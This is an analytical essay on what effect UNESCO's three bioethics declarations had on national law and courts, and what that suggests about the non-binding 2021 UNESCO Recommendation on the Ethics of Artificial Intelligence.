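# What became of UNESCO's bioethics declarations, and what that suggests for global AI ethics agreements

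## The declarations, the AI recommendation and their legal force

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has written ethical standards for new technologies since the 1990s. Its General Conference, the assembly in which each member state has one vote, adopted three declarations on genetics and bioethics in 1997, 2003 and 2005, and a recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence in November 2021. By UNESCO's count, 193 member states adopted the AI text. They did so by acclamation, so no state's vote is on record.

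Nearly every state adopted these four texts, but none has a legal duty to carry out what they ask for. Lawyers call such texts non-binding instruments, or soft law. The declarations are now between 21 and 29 years old, long enough for researchers to look for effects. The AI recommendation is only five, but it came out of the same office. Outside experts wrote UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) with support from UNESCO's Bioethics and Ethics of Science Section.

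### What the four texts contain

UNESCO's General Conference adopted the *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights* (the 1997 genome declaration) on 11 November 1997, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it a year later. Three of its 25 articles matter most for judging what became of it, among them Articles 11 and 6. Under Article 11, states are not to permit practices contrary to human dignity, and its only example is the reproductive cloning of human beings. States later tried and failed to agree on a UN treaty against such cloning. Article 6 prohibits genetic discrimination, such as an employer's refusal to hire someone who carries a gene for a disease. It covers only discrimination that is meant to infringe human rights, freedoms and dignity, or has that effect, so a government that lets insurers charge carriers more can argue that it has not breached the article.

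The 1997 declaration mentions germ-line interventions, which alter eggs, sperm or embryos in ways that descendants inherit, only in Article 24. The article gives them as an example of practices that "could be contrary to human dignity" and that a UNESCO committee should examine. The declaration does not prohibit them, so it is wrong to cite it as a ban on heritable gene editing.

UNESCO's *International Declaration on Human Genetic Data* (the 2003 genetic data declaration) is narrower and more technical. Under it, researchers and clinics should obtain "prior, free, informed and express consent" before they collect genetic data or samples. They should not pass identifiable data to employers, insurers or schools unless the person agrees or domestic law allows it for an important public interest. In the preamble, the member states welcomed the 1997 declaration's impact on national legislation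 but named no laws.

The broadest of the three is UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights*, which the General Conference adopted by acclamation on 19 October 2005. It covers medicine, the life sciences and related technologies as applied to human beings. Article 19 calls for independent ethics committees to review research projects on people, advise on ethical problems in clinics, assess new science and technology, and encourage public debate. In many countries different bodies do these jobs. A research ethics committee approves or refuses individual studies, while a national bioethics committee advises the government and the public. A country whose hospitals already had research committees in 2005 could therefore claim to satisfy part of Article 19 without doing anything new. Under Article 22, states should put the principles into practice through laws, administrative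 steps or any other "appropriate measures", and each government decides which measures are appropriate.

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) carries the year of its printing; the General Conference adopted it on 23 November 2021, and it is the 2021 AI recommendation in what follows. It is far longer than the declarations, with 141 numbered paragraphs and eleven areas of policy. Some of its provisions are concrete enough to check:

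- Nobody should use AI systems for social scoring (rating people by their conduct) or for mass surveillance (paragraph 26).
- Governments should adopt a regulatory framework for ethical impact assessments, in which public authorities in particular work out the likely consequences of an AI system and try to prevent the harmful ones (paragraph 53).
- States should not give AI systems legal personality (paragraph 68).

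### Declaration, recommendation, convention

UNESCO gives "declaration" and "recommendation" exact meanings. The two differ more in what a state must do after the vote than in what the text contains.

| | Convention | Recommendation | Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority needed | Two-thirds | Simple | Simple |
| Whom the content binds | States that ratify it | No state | No state |
| Duty to put it before national authorities within a year | Yes | Yes | No |
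| Duty to report to UNESCO | Yes | Yes | None in the Constitution |

The duties come from UNESCO's *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022), a treaty that member states have accepted. Under Article IV.4, the texts submitted to member states are either conventions or recommendations. A convention is a treaty. In a recommendation, according to UNESCO's *Rules of Procedure concerning recommendations to Member States and international conventions*, the General Conference sets out principles and norms and "invites" states to take whatever legislative or other steps may be required to apply them. If a draft convention wins a simple majority but not two-thirds, the Conference may turn it into a draft recommendation.

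The invitation comes with procedural obligations. Within a year of the close of the session that adopted the recommendation, each state must submit it to its "competent authorities", the bodies with the power to act on it, such as a parliament or a ministry. Under Article VIII, the state must then report to UNESCO on the action it has taken. In the edition of the Rules that includes the 1989 amendments, the first report is due at least two months before the next ordinary session of the General Conference, which meets every two years, and the Conference may request further reports. The Conference considers the states' reports and sends its comments, in general reports, to the member states and the United Nations.

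These obligations are mandatory but minimal. A state has met them in full if its parliament receives a recommendation and ignores it, and the state then reports that it took no action. The Constitution sets no penalty for failing to report, although it does take away the vote of a state that falls too far behind on its dues.

UNESCO's culture programme shows most clearly how the duty works in practice. It has three recommendations, on artists, historic cities and museums, and all member states have to report on them every four years. *Evaluation of UNESCO's Periodic Reporting on the Culture Sector's Conventions and Recommendations* (Sediakina-Rivière and Saunders, 2024) drew on 216 survey responses from 110 countries and on interviews with UNESCO staff and the experts who analyse the reports. Reporting on the culture texts, conventions included, took a lot of work, with an average of 56 people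 contributing in each country. Response rates had risen for nearly all the texts since the previous round but were still too low to show regional or global patterns. Governments described their own conduct, often without sources, and many of the questions allowed only a yes or a no. UNESCO's governing bodies then spent little time on the results. The evaluation did not cover AI, but the constitutional duty is the same, so the findings are a fair guide to what reporting on the AI recommendation will produce.

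Neither the Constitution's articles on submission and reporting nor the Rules of Procedure mention declarations. The General Conference adopts a declaration as it takes any ordinary decision, and states then owe UNESCO nothing further unless the declaration itself provides for it. The 2003 declaration did so in Article 25, which made two committees responsible for monitoring the declaration and evaluating its implementation, partly "on the basis of reports provided by States".

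The International Bioethics Committee (IBC), created in 1993, has 36 independent experts appointed by UNESCO's Director-General. It prepared the early drafts of the declarations and advises on how to follow them up. The Intergovernmental Bioethics Committee (IGBC), founded in 1998, has 36 member states elected by the General Conference. It examines the IBC's advice and gives the governments' view of it.

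The committees have a smaller role in the 2005 bioethics declaration because the negotiators removed reporting from the text. UNESCO is to promote and disseminate the principles with the committees' help, but nobody is responsible for checking whether states apply them.

Unlike the declarations, the 2021 AI recommendation carries duties to submit and to report. UNESCO's *Final report on the draft text of the Recommendation on the Ethics* (2021) notes that it was prepared under the Article IV.4 procedure, which imposes those duties. A reader could miss the duty to report, since the recommendation's own chapter on monitoring does not require states to report to UNESCO. The operative paragraph may also mislead, because it recommends that states apply the provisions "on a voluntary basis", words that were absent from the experts' draft of September 2020. Adding them did not change the legal position,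 because a recommendation's content was never binding. The duty to report comes from UNESCO's Constitution, so it applies even to a state that follows none of the provisions.

### Why the states preferred texts that do not bind

UNESCO has said it chose declarations in bioethics because they are quicker to produce than a treaty, more states will agree to them, and they are more flexible.

Recommendations have an advantage over conventions in speed, though mostly after the vote. A convention does not bind a state until that state ratifies it, which can take many years or never happen. Before the vote, the two take equally long. The General Conference must first decide that a subject needs an international text, and under the Rules of Procedure it may not vote on that text before its next ordinary session. The AI recommendation took the minimum time, from a mandate in November 2019 to adoption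 in November 2021. These Rules do not cover declarations, which can in principle be adopted faster.

The 2005 talks illustrate how a non-binding declaration can win wider agreement than a treaty. A cable from the US mission to UNESCO, partly available on the New Zealand news site Scoop as *Cablegate* (2005), describes one informal meeting on 17 May. The American delegate said access to health care was not a bioethics issue and wanted respect for human life among the declaration's aims. India said bioethics included bringing medicine to people who need it. Brazil's delegate thought the world was split over the treatment of human life, and Japan's wanted to avoid the subject. Five months later the General Conference adopted a text that included both access to health care and essential medicines (Article 14) and "respect for the life of human beings" (Article 2). It is hard to imagine the same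 governments accepting both as treaty obligations.

Flexibility lets general principles outlast a particular technique and lets each state fit them to its own law. But it also makes some principles very hard to violate. Article 7 of the 2005 text, for example, which covers people who cannot consent to research or treatment, refers back to domestic law several times.

The delegates at the May meeting also argued about whether to use "shall" or "should". Japan wanted "should" throughout because the document would not bind anyone. Peru said that because the text was non-binding, "we have the luxury" of using "shall". Canada answered that courts may give weight to a principle in mandatory terms even if the document that contains it has no legal force. Canada was willing to consider "shall" for established legal rights, with careful drafting, and Mexico took a similar position. The United States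 thought even this went too far, since lawyers would have to work out which obligations already existed, and loose summaries might inflate them. This is the American side's account, and only part of the cable is public. If Canada was right, some court judgments should show the influence of UNESCO's declarations.

The cautious side largely won. Under the 2005 bioethics declaration, UNESCO "shall promote and disseminate" the principles, while states "should" act on them. The drafters used a third form for some principles, so human dignity and human rights "are to be fully respected". The rule on discrimination shows the shift from "shall" to "should". In 1997 no one "shall be subjected to" genetic discrimination; in 2003 "every effort should be made" to prevent discriminatory uses of genetic data; in 2005 no one "should be" discriminated against. The wording on ethics committees became stronger.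 In 1997 states should merely "recognize the value of promoting" them, but by 2005 committees "should be established, promoted and supported". Perhaps governments were more willing to promise an inexpensive committee than a right that someone might claim in court. Three texts are limited evidence, but the pattern suggests looking for implementation first in ethics committees.

The argument over legal status came back in 2021. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) records that Russia and Iran asked for a reference to domestic legislation in the AI recommendation's paragraph on open data. A large majority refused because the recommendation was non-binding and everyone understood that national law would be respected. Peru had argued that a text could stay strong because it was not binding, and this time that reasoning prevailed.

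Yet the delegates negotiated the wording closely. Between the two formal sessions they spent more than 40 hours on over 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs. They agreed to stop calling access to information a right. Singapore formally recorded its concern that a passage on sharing code and datasets might infringe privacy and intellectual property, and Japan said it was important to leave open the discussion of legal personality for AI. Negotiating wording is a diplomat's job, so this is weak evidence that governments expected to be held to the text, but it does count against the idea that they thought it meaningless.

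Far fewer states negotiated the text than adopted it. Of the 193 member states, 102 took part in the formal sessions and 48 sent written comments on the draft. The United States, which was not a member of UNESCO at the time, attended as an observer. For many of the states that adopted the text by acclamation, there is no sign that anyone in government had worked through it.

States argued about monitoring until the end of the negotiations. Russia objected that the chapter on it put too much emphasis on evaluation, which it did not consider UNESCO's job, and wanted UNESCO to offer the ethical impact assessment and the readiness assessment (a study of how prepared a country is for AI) only on request. Many states disagreed, and the chapter stayed. But they also pointed out that paragraph 49 already limited UNESCO's help to "interested Member States", a phrase negotiators had added a few weeks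 earlier. UNESCO therefore assesses only states that want an assessment under the recommendation.

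## How to tell whether a declaration changed anything

Asking whether a declaration worked can mean asking about implementation or attribution. Implementation is action that puts the text into effect in law, in oversight bodies or in practice. Attribution means showing that the text caused the action, not just that the action came later. For example, a country that has required informed consent in medical research since 1990 complies with the consent article of the 2005 bioethics declaration, but the declaration did not cause that requirement.

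Since 2002 UNESCO has tried several times to find out what effect its declarations had. It has learned a little about their implementation and almost nothing about whether they caused any changes, mostly because it skipped some of the checks below.

### Six checks

An assessor should establish what a declaration calls for before looking at any country. Otherwise almost anything a government does in the field can count as a success. Some requests are much stronger than others. The 2003 genetic data declaration says that states "should take all appropriate measures" to give effect to its principles, but only that they "may consider" a framework for managing genetic data. Much of the 1997 genome declaration calls for publicity. UNESCO's 1999 guidelines for carrying it out made dissemination the priority, and the tasks they list include translations, conferences, a simple commentary on each article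 and multimedia exhibitions for young people. A government that paid for a translation and hosted a conference did some of what UNESCO asked, but this doesn't show whether anyone in a genetic study was better protected as a result. An assessor who wants to know that should check compliance with the article on consent.

It also helps to look for a provision that other texts don't contain. The preamble of UNESCO's 2005 declaration lists several older texts on the same subject: the Declaration of Helsinki (the World Medical Association's principles for research on people, from 1964), the research guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (1982), and the Council of Europe's convention on biomedicine (1997). A law on informed consent could have come from any of them. A bioethics law that covered "social responsibility and health", the subject of Article 14,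 would be better evidence of the declaration's influence. According to an American delegation cable posted on Scoop, the experts who drafted the declaration were proud of having widened bioethics to include social responsibility.

Laws, institutions and practice have to be checked separately, because any one of them can change without the others. A statute shows that a parliament voted for a rule, but finding out whether hospitals follow it takes inspections, court cases, consent forms or interviews with patients. A decree that sets up a committee is weak evidence of change unless there is also a budget, a list of members and a record of meetings. Even counting committees is difficult. UNESCO's (2017) evaluation of its bioethics programme reports 19 new national bioethics committees in 2015 alone, while an annex to the evaluation gives eight for the whole of 2010–2016.

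Comparing dates is the easiest check, and it is most decisive when the result is negative. A law from 1998 cannot be an effect of a declaration from 2005. However, drafts circulate before a vote, so a government that took part in the negotiations could have legislated early, and a parliament can amend an old law to fit a new text. When the law came later, the relevant date is when officials began to draft it, since a bill that passed in 2007 may have been drafted in 2002. A law that passes this check might be an effect of the declaration, but the dates alone cannot establish that it was.

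If a statute, judgment or committee guideline cites the declaration, its author knew the text and thought it worth mentioning. But citations can overstate the declaration's influence, because a judge may add one to a conclusion already reached, or understate it, because a drafter may copy a whole article without acknowledgment. The purpose of the citations also matters, since a rising count could be evidence of harm. The bioethicist Richard Ashcroft predicted that anyone who cited the 2005 declaration in litigation or policymaking would probably do so to show that standards weaker than those of Helsinki were internationally acceptable.

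Interviews with the people who wrote a law give the most direct evidence of what caused it, because they can say which documents they used and which arguments prevailed. But their memories fade, and some will give a UN agency too much credit out of politeness if it trained or funded them. The interviewer should ask which texts they used before mentioning UNESCO, and should look for early drafts that confirm the answer. Researchers did interviews of this kind in Kenya and South Africa.

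The hardest question is what would have happened without the declaration. The usual method is to compare states that adopted a text with similar states that did not, but nearly every state adopted these declarations, so there are hardly any others to compare them with. Researchers can instead compare the pace of lawmaking before and after the text, or countries that received UNESCO's help with countries that did not, but these methods are imperfect. The second comparison tends to overstate UNESCO's effect, since a government is more likely to ask for help when it already means to act. Researchers can also follow a single country closely and test rival explanations, such as a research scandal, a foreign funder's conditions or a treaty, though this is imperfect too. The best evidence they can realistically hope for is a country that had no plans for a law before the declaration, then copied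 an unusual provision from it, and whose officials say they did so.

### The 2002 questionnaire

Under the 1999 guidelines, UNESCO was to evaluate the 1997 declaration's worldwide impact in 2002. The two bioethics committees would examine the findings together, and the Director-General would submit them to the governing bodies in 2003. Ko'ichiro Matsuura, the Director-General at the time, called such a follow-up system "quite an innovation for an instrument that has no binding force".

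UNESCO sent out about 2,500 questionnaires for the evaluation and got about 100 back, a response rate of 4%. Very few of the replies came from states, although the declaration calls mainly on states to act. The official report nevertheless called the declaration an authority.

A hundred replies cannot support that. People who know and like a text are more likely to fill in a form about it, so the 4% who answered probably thought better of the declaration than the 96% who did not. It is also unclear why so few people replied. The declaration may have been little known, or the forms may have gone to the wrong people. Even a full set of replies would have shown only what people believed about the declaration's influence, and someone would still have had to compare those beliefs with the laws and their dates.

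The preamble of the 2003 declaration repeated the report's claim of influence. This was a diplomatic courtesy rather than a finding, even though about 190 governments endorsed the preamble. Almost none of them had responded to the only survey behind the claim.

### The refusal to report

Regular reports from governments would have been a better source than a questionnaire. The 2003 declaration provided for them, and so did the draft of the 2005 declaration until the last round of talks, in June 2005. The American cable on Scoop lists deleting that provision among the delegation's successes. The stated reason was that the text was a declaration and not a binding instrument. The United States had the concept of "implementation" and a reference to future instruments removed for the same reason.

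This is a weak legal argument, since states must report on UNESCO's recommendations, which are also non-binding, and the 2003 declaration was no more binding than its successor. The objection makes more sense as policy. The cable ends with a promise to watch for any effort to turn the declaration into a convention, and a reporting system would have looked like a step in that direction.

The American mission was writing to Washington about its own achievements, so it may have exaggerated its part. However, ninety states took part in the talks and the meeting reached consensus on a text without reports, so the other states were willing to accept the omission, whoever pressed for it.

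UNESCO's General Conference made a weaker request in the resolution that adopted the declaration, calling on member states "to notify the Director-General regularly" of steps they had taken to implement the principles. This restored the word that the Americans had removed from the declaration. But the resolution set no dates or format for the answers and assigned nobody to compare them. It also asked the Director-General to report at the next session on how the resolution was being carried out, which UNESCO could do largely by describing its own translations and meetings.

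Government reports would have given researchers a list of laws and committees with dates, which is most of what they need for the early checks. The reports would have been much less useful for judging whether UNESCO caused those changes, because a government that wants to look cooperative has good reason to credit UNESCO with a law it was going to pass anyway.

### The Observatory counts

UNESCO's other source was a database of legislation and guidelines, one of six free online ethics databases it set up between 2005 and 2008 as the Global Ethics Observatory. The database matches its entries to the declarations' principles, so readers can look up which national instruments correspond to which declaration. In July 2012 the matches were as follows.

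| | 2003 genetic data declaration | 2005 bioethics declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Instruments matched to it | 54 | 638 |
| Of these, later than the declaration | 9 | 57 |
| Share that came later | 16.7% | 8.9% |
| Years between adoption and the count | about 8.75 | about 6.75 |

Of the 638 instruments that matched the 2005 declaration, 581 were older than it. Those 581 cannot be effects of the adopted text unless they were amended later, so counting all 638 as evidence of the declaration's influence is a serious mistake. The older instruments show instead that the declaration largely restated what some countries already had in law.

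The 8.9% figure also doesn't measure how much of its possible influence the declaration had, because it compares less than seven years of new law with decades of old law. If states had passed such laws at a steady pace and the declaration had made no difference, a database going back 30 years from July 2012 would have 22.5% of its entries dated after the declaration. In a database going back 76 years, the share would be 8.9%, the same as in the Observatory. The result therefore depends heavily on how many old statutes the collectors happened to include. Each additional one lowers the share without changing the declaration's influence.

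The gap between the two declarations is no more informative. The 2003 text had two more years to show results, and genetic data is a younger subject, with less old law to lower the percentage. There are so few entries that two more recent laws would have raised its share from 16.7% to almost 20%.

The contents of the database also have problems. Australia alone accounts for 134 entries, roughly a fifth of the total, which probably reflects how easy its laws were to find more than any special commitment to bioethics. Some matches are very loose, such as Kenya's Water Act, which is presumably listed because Article 14 mentions access to water. It is hard to believe that a bioethics declaration would ever prompt a water law. Loose matches inflate the counts of both old and new instruments. So the declaration may have influenced fewer than 57 laws, since some or all of those may have had nothing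 to do with it, or more, because the collectors must have missed laws, particularly recent ones.

Repeating the count today would not help much, because it would miss many laws from the years when a slow effect should have become visible. The Observatory's database of legislation and guidelines grew from 468 entries in December 2009 to 797 in May 2017, but according to UNESCO's 2017 evaluation, staff had not actively maintained the Observatory since the end of 2013.

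It would be more useful to count countries, so that Australia counts only once. One would list the countries that had no rule on a given point in 2005, see how many had one some years later, and compare that with the number that had acted in the same length of time before 2005. The comparison with the earlier period is important because a field in which lawmaking was already speeding up will produce many new laws after any date.

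### What the evaluators could establish

In 2008–9, UNESCO's internal evaluators looked at whether the declarations had changed anything. They found national laws that reflected the declarations' principles, but too little evidence to credit UNESCO with those laws. This leaves open whether the declarations had no effect or an effect that nobody had recorded.

The records had improved little by the 2017 evaluation, which covered 2010 to 2016. UNESCO had set no targets for most of its performance indicators, so the evaluators could not measure progress in all areas. The indicators mostly counted activities and products, such as the number of countries supported or reports written. The 2010–2011 plan included monitoring the impact of events that promoted the declarations. But according to the evaluation's annex, the bioethics section tried to build its own monitoring system and failed for lack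 of staff, and there was "no data or information on the impact of programmes".

The evaluators sent one of their surveys to 200 partner organisations and 195 member states, and 84 replied. That 21% response rate is about five times the rate in 2002, but the overview gives no separate figure for states. The evaluation still concluded that the 2005 declaration "continues to be a critical reference point for global action". There is reason for some caution, because 16 of the 35 people listed as interviewed are current or former UNESCO staff, and another eight sat on its advisory bodies or held university chairs under its name. They are well placed to say how UNESCO uses the declaration, but they would know mostly at second hand what a health ministry does with it.

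A lack of money explains part of this. After a financial crisis at UNESCO, spending on the programme's activities fell from about $2.2 million in 2010–2011 to $400,000 in 2012–2013. When the evaluators recommended a theory of change, an account of how the training programmes were supposed to lead to results, the managers said they could not afford the consultant it would require. They responded in much the same way to a proposed review of the Observatory. But the weakness is not limited to bioethics. In a synthesis of its evaluations, UNESCO found that many of them showed inconsistent use of monitoring to assess effectiveness and impact.

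As of December 2026, no later UNESCO evaluation appears to have gone further than the 2008–9 one in examining whether changes can be attributed to the declarations. *Evaluation of the Knowledge Products of the Social and Human Sciences Sector* (Breard, 2023) covers the output of the UNESCO sector that runs the bioethics programme, not what states have done with the declarations.

### When the cause matters

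UNESCO staff reply that it matters whether states adhere to the principles, not what made them do so.

For some purposes, it doesn't matter where a rule came from. A patient about to join a drug trial needs to know whether an independent committee has reviewed it, regardless of whose idea the committee was. The same goes for a research funder choosing a country to work in, or an official looking for gaps in national law. All of them are judging present conditions, so the 581 older instruments in the Observatory are as useful to them as the 57 newer ones.

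Adherence to a past declaration is a poor basis for predicting what a new one will do. If 60 out of 100 countries have the kind of law a declaration calls for ten years after it was adopted, adherence is 60%. But if 50 of them had the law beforehand and another eight were already drafting it, the declaration led to two of those laws at most. A government that attributed the full 60% to the declaration, and expected the same from a new agreement in a field where hardly any countries had legislated, would be disappointed. The same mistake would mislead a donor choosing between funding another declaration and funding inspectors.

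The reply is also hard to reconcile with the declaration's purpose. The first aim listed in Article 2 of the 2005 text is to provide a framework of principles "to guide States in the formulation of their legislation". If a state would have passed the same law without the declaration, the declaration did not guide that law, however good the law may be.

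## What reached national law

Many countries have laws that match something in the declarations, but only in a few is it possible to show that the drafters worked from a UNESCO text. The clearest examples are in Latin America. Elsewhere, governments usually had a more pressing reason to legislate. The best-documented subjects are reproductive cloning, changes to the germ line, genetic discrimination and consent to research.

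### Cloning and germ-line editing

Dozens of countries ban reproductive cloning, the one practice that the 1997 declaration singles out as something states should not permit. Some ban it by statute and others by weaker rules, such as China's 2003 ethics guidelines. The declaration's effect should be easiest to find here, but the declaration and the bans had a common cause. In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, and politicians in many countries called for laws. Peru banned human cloning in its General Health Law of 15 July 1997, almost four months before the General Conference adopted the declaration. Chile followed in 2006. A 2012 judgment of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights cites both laws.

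The United States has never enacted a federal ban on human cloning. The House of Representatives voted for one in 2001 and again in 2003, but the Senate did not pass it, mainly because senators disagreed about whether to also ban cloning embryos for research. The UN treaty failed because of the same disagreement. The 1997 declaration could not settle the issue because it bans only cloning to produce a child.

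The data on germ-line editing are much better. Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020), in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, searched for policies in 106 countries and found relevant documents in 96. Seventy countries prohibited heritable genome editing, which means starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Another five prohibited it with exceptions, and none explicitly permitted it. These figures are in *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*, a press statement from the Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group that two of the researchers worked for. Fewer countries had policies on editing embryos that stay in the laboratory. Eleven permitted it, 23 prohibited it (four of them with exceptions) and 56 had no policy.

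As of December 2026, there appears to be no newer count of the same breadth. *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework*, a review covering events through 2025, still describes the rules worldwide as fragmented and largely voluntary. Like UNESCO, the World Health Organization has been slow to check its own work. Its 2021 governance framework for genome editing called for a review after three years, but no assessment had appeared by the end of 2025.

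In counting 70 prohibitions, Baylis and her colleagues included guidelines, codes and international treaties as well as legislation. A country could therefore qualify because it had ratified the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention or because a ministry had issued a guideline. They quote each document in their country tables, published as *Supplementary Appendix Tables SA1-SA6*. The source for Benin, for example, is a 2015 children's code with a section on assisted procreation.

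An earlier survey of 39 countries did separate bans in legislation from bans in guidelines only. According to *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*, 25 countries had the first kind and four had the second (China, India, Ireland and Japan). Nine were ambiguous. The survey classed only the United States as "restrictive", because no law prohibited the practice but regulators would turn down any proposed trial. Yet *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) lists the United States among the 70 countries with clear policies against heritable editing. The share of countries with some kind of ban was 74% in the smaller survey and 71% in the larger one. The samples differ too much to show a trend, but there is no sign of a rise.

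The survey was not designed to explain the bans. In *Response to Levrier re* (2021), Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn wrote that they had classified countries by what the documents currently allow, and had not examined each policy in its national or international context. The 1997 declaration probably did not cause most of the bans, because it does not ask for a ban on germ-line intervention and some of the strictest bans are older. Germany made it a crime to alter human germ-line cells in 1990, and France prohibited genetic changes meant to modify a person's descendants in 1994.

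French bioethics law probably influenced UNESCO's genome declaration, rather than the other way around. Noëlle Lenoir wrote a 1991 report for the French government that helped prepare the country's 1994 bioethics laws. She then led UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee, as its first president, while it drafted the declaration, which was adopted after the French laws.

### Genetic discrimination

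The best-known statutes on genetic discrimination, those of the United States and Canada, have domestic origins that are easy to trace. Louise Slaughter, a congresswoman from New York, introduced the first version of the American bill in 1995, two years before the genome declaration. By then the United States had been out of UNESCO for more than a decade. The bill became law in 2008 as the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act.

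Congress gave its reasons in the findings at the start of the act. It cited old state laws that allowed the sterilisation of people with supposed genetic defects, the compulsory screening of African Americans for sickle-cell anaemia in the 1970s, and the genetic screening of job applicants at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, which led to a court case. All of these examples are American, and the findings do not mention UNESCO.

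In Canada, Senator James Cowan's bill became the Genetic Non-Discrimination Act in May 2017. Patients' groups supported it, while the insurance industry and Justin Trudeau's cabinet opposed it. The act makes it a crime to require someone to take a genetic test as a condition of a contract or service. Canada had joined in adopting all three declarations, but its government's support for them was not enough to produce this law. The act came 20 years after the first declaration, and it passed only because members of the governing party voted against their own ministers.

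The American bill is older than the declaration, and the idea that genetic discrimination is wrong was already familiar from the ethics programme of the Human Genome Project, which began in 1990. UNESCO may still have helped to make it a recognised wrong, and campaigners everywhere may have benefited, but the numbers outside North America are small. The Observatory matched nine later instruments to the genetic data declaration, and not all of them concern discrimination.

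### Where drafters borrowed UNESCO's words

The most obvious borrowing is in Mexican law. In November 2011, Mexico's Congress added a chapter on the human genome to the General Health Law. Article 103 Bis repeats the first sentence of the 1997 declaration almost word for word, describing the genome as the basis of the "fundamental unity of all members of the human family" and of the recognition of their inherent dignity and diversity. The next article calls the genome the heritage of humanity, as does the declaration's second sentence. Another prohibits discrimination based on genetic characteristics and, like the declaration's Article 6, refers to rights, freedoms and dignity.

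The Declaration of Helsinki contains nothing like these phrases, so the drafters probably took them from UNESCO. But the chapter does not name UNESCO, so a researcher who searched Mexican law for citations would miss it.

Chile's 2006 law banning cloning also bears a trace of the declaration. It describes knowledge of the human genome as the common heritage of humanity, and adds that nobody may own the genome or any part of it. The declaration is weaker on ownership, saying only that the genome in its natural state should not give rise to financial gain.

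Both laws pass the checks on dates and on unusual provisions, which shows that their drafters used the declaration. Almost none of the bans on germ-line editing offer such evidence. But the checks don't show that Mexico or Chile legislated because of the declaration. A parliament that has decided to write a law on the genome needs wording, and UNESCO had a text ready in Spanish that the country's own government had already approved. Some of the borrowed wording also requires little of governments. No ministry has to change anything because the genome is the heritage of humanity, though a patient could try to use the article on discrimination.

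The declarations had least to add on consent to research, because so much law on it already existed. Brazil is nevertheless a favourite example of UNESCO's influence, since its research rules cite all three declarations. The National Health Council (Conselho Nacional de Saúde) set out these rules in *Resolução Nº 466, de 12 de dezembro de 2012*, which applies to all research on people in the country. Its preamble lists the "recent international documents" that the council considered. The list begins with the Declaration of Helsinki and two UN human rights treaties and ends with the UNESCO texts, the last of which is "the Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights, of 2004".

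The year is wrong, which suggests that nobody checked. A wrong date would mean little if the rest of the resolution drew on the declaration, but most of it seems to come from elsewhere:

- The council had required written consent since its Resolution 1 of 1988, nine years before the first of the three declarations. Resolution 196 of 1996, which replaced it, called for its own periodic revision, so the council had a reason to write new rules whatever UNESCO did.
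- The principles it names first are autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice. These are the four principles of the American bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose textbook appeared in 1979.
- The consent rules are far more detailed than UNESCO's. The form must cover eight points, among them compensation for harm, and both the participant and the researcher must initial every page of two copies.
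- The rule on placebos is a close translation of a paragraph in the 2000 version of Helsinki. The rule that sponsors must give participants the best proven treatment after a trial uses Helsinki's wording too, and adds that access must be free and without a time limit.

The council took more care in citing the Declaration of Helsinki. The preamble lists the years of five revisions and stops at 2000, although the World Medical Association revised the text again in 2008. Brazil had objected to the 2008 revision, so the council probably left it out deliberately. The UNESCO declarations seem to be there to complete the list, and citing them adds nothing to the rules on consent. They may have had more influence on the passages about lasting benefits for the communities where research takes place, since the 2005 declaration has an article on that subject, but the resolution does not follow that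 article's wording.

In 2024 Brazil's Congress passed Law 14,874, a statute on research with people that outranks the council's resolutions. Brazilian statutes do not normally begin by listing the texts that inspired them. A citation of UNESCO can therefore disappear when a rule moves from a resolution to a statute, even if the rule stays the same, and anyone measuring influence by counting citations would see a decline.

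### What the courts did with the declarations

In 2005, Canada warned that judges might give weight to a text without legal force. The Inter-American Court has since done so, though not in the case where one would most expect it.

That case is *Artavia Murillo* (2012). Costa Rica's constitutional court had struck down a decree allowing in vitro fertilisation, reasoning that embryos have a right to life, and several infertile couples complained. The Inter-American Court held that an embryo is not a person under the American Convention, and that conception in the Convention's sense occurs only when the embryo implants in the uterus.

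The judges readily consulted sources outside the Convention. On the status of the embryo, they discussed the Oviedo Convention, which no Latin American state had ratified, along with a European Union directive on patents and a long series of European judgments. On reproductive health, they quoted the non-binding programmes of the UN conferences in Cairo and Beijing. On the right to benefit from scientific progress, they cited a 1975 General Assembly declaration. They did not use UNESCO's 2005 declaration in this part of their reasoning, although it was by then seven years old and has an article on sharing the benefits of research.

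Costa Rica apparently didn't rely on the UNESCO declaration either. One of the declaration's aims is respect for "the life of human beings", a phrase the American delegation had pressed for, and this would have suited a government defending embryos. In the Court's account, however, Costa Rica relied on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the UN covenant on civil and political rights and two texts on the rights of the child. If neither the judges nor the losing government relied on the UNESCO text in a case about reproductive medicine, it can't have had much standing among the lawyers involved.

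The declaration fared better four years later, in *Case of I.V. v. Bolivia* (2016). A Peruvian refugee complained that doctors in a Bolivian public hospital had sterilised her in 2000 without her informed consent. According to CGLJ's *IACtHR Holds Bolivia Responsible for Forced Sterilization in Landmark Judgment*, this was the first time the Court had examined consent to medical treatment. The Court observed that the Americas had no bioethics treaty setting out what informed consent requires, and it looked to other texts to help interpret the rule. Ministerio Público de Panamá's *Cuaderno 10 Jurisprudencia Corte IDH Derecho a la Salud* (2021), a casebook from Panama's public prosecutors, quotes this passage to explain why it reprints the whole 2005 declaration as its first annex.

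The declaration supported the judgment in *I.V.* but did not decide it. Bolivia was responsible because it had violated the American Convention, a treaty it had ratified. Hevia and Constantin, in *Gendered Power Relations and Informed Consent*, see the ruling as resting on personal autonomy. A sterilisation without consent would fail any standard of consent the judges might have chosen. The declaration would matter more in a harder case, such as one where a patient had signed a form without understanding it.

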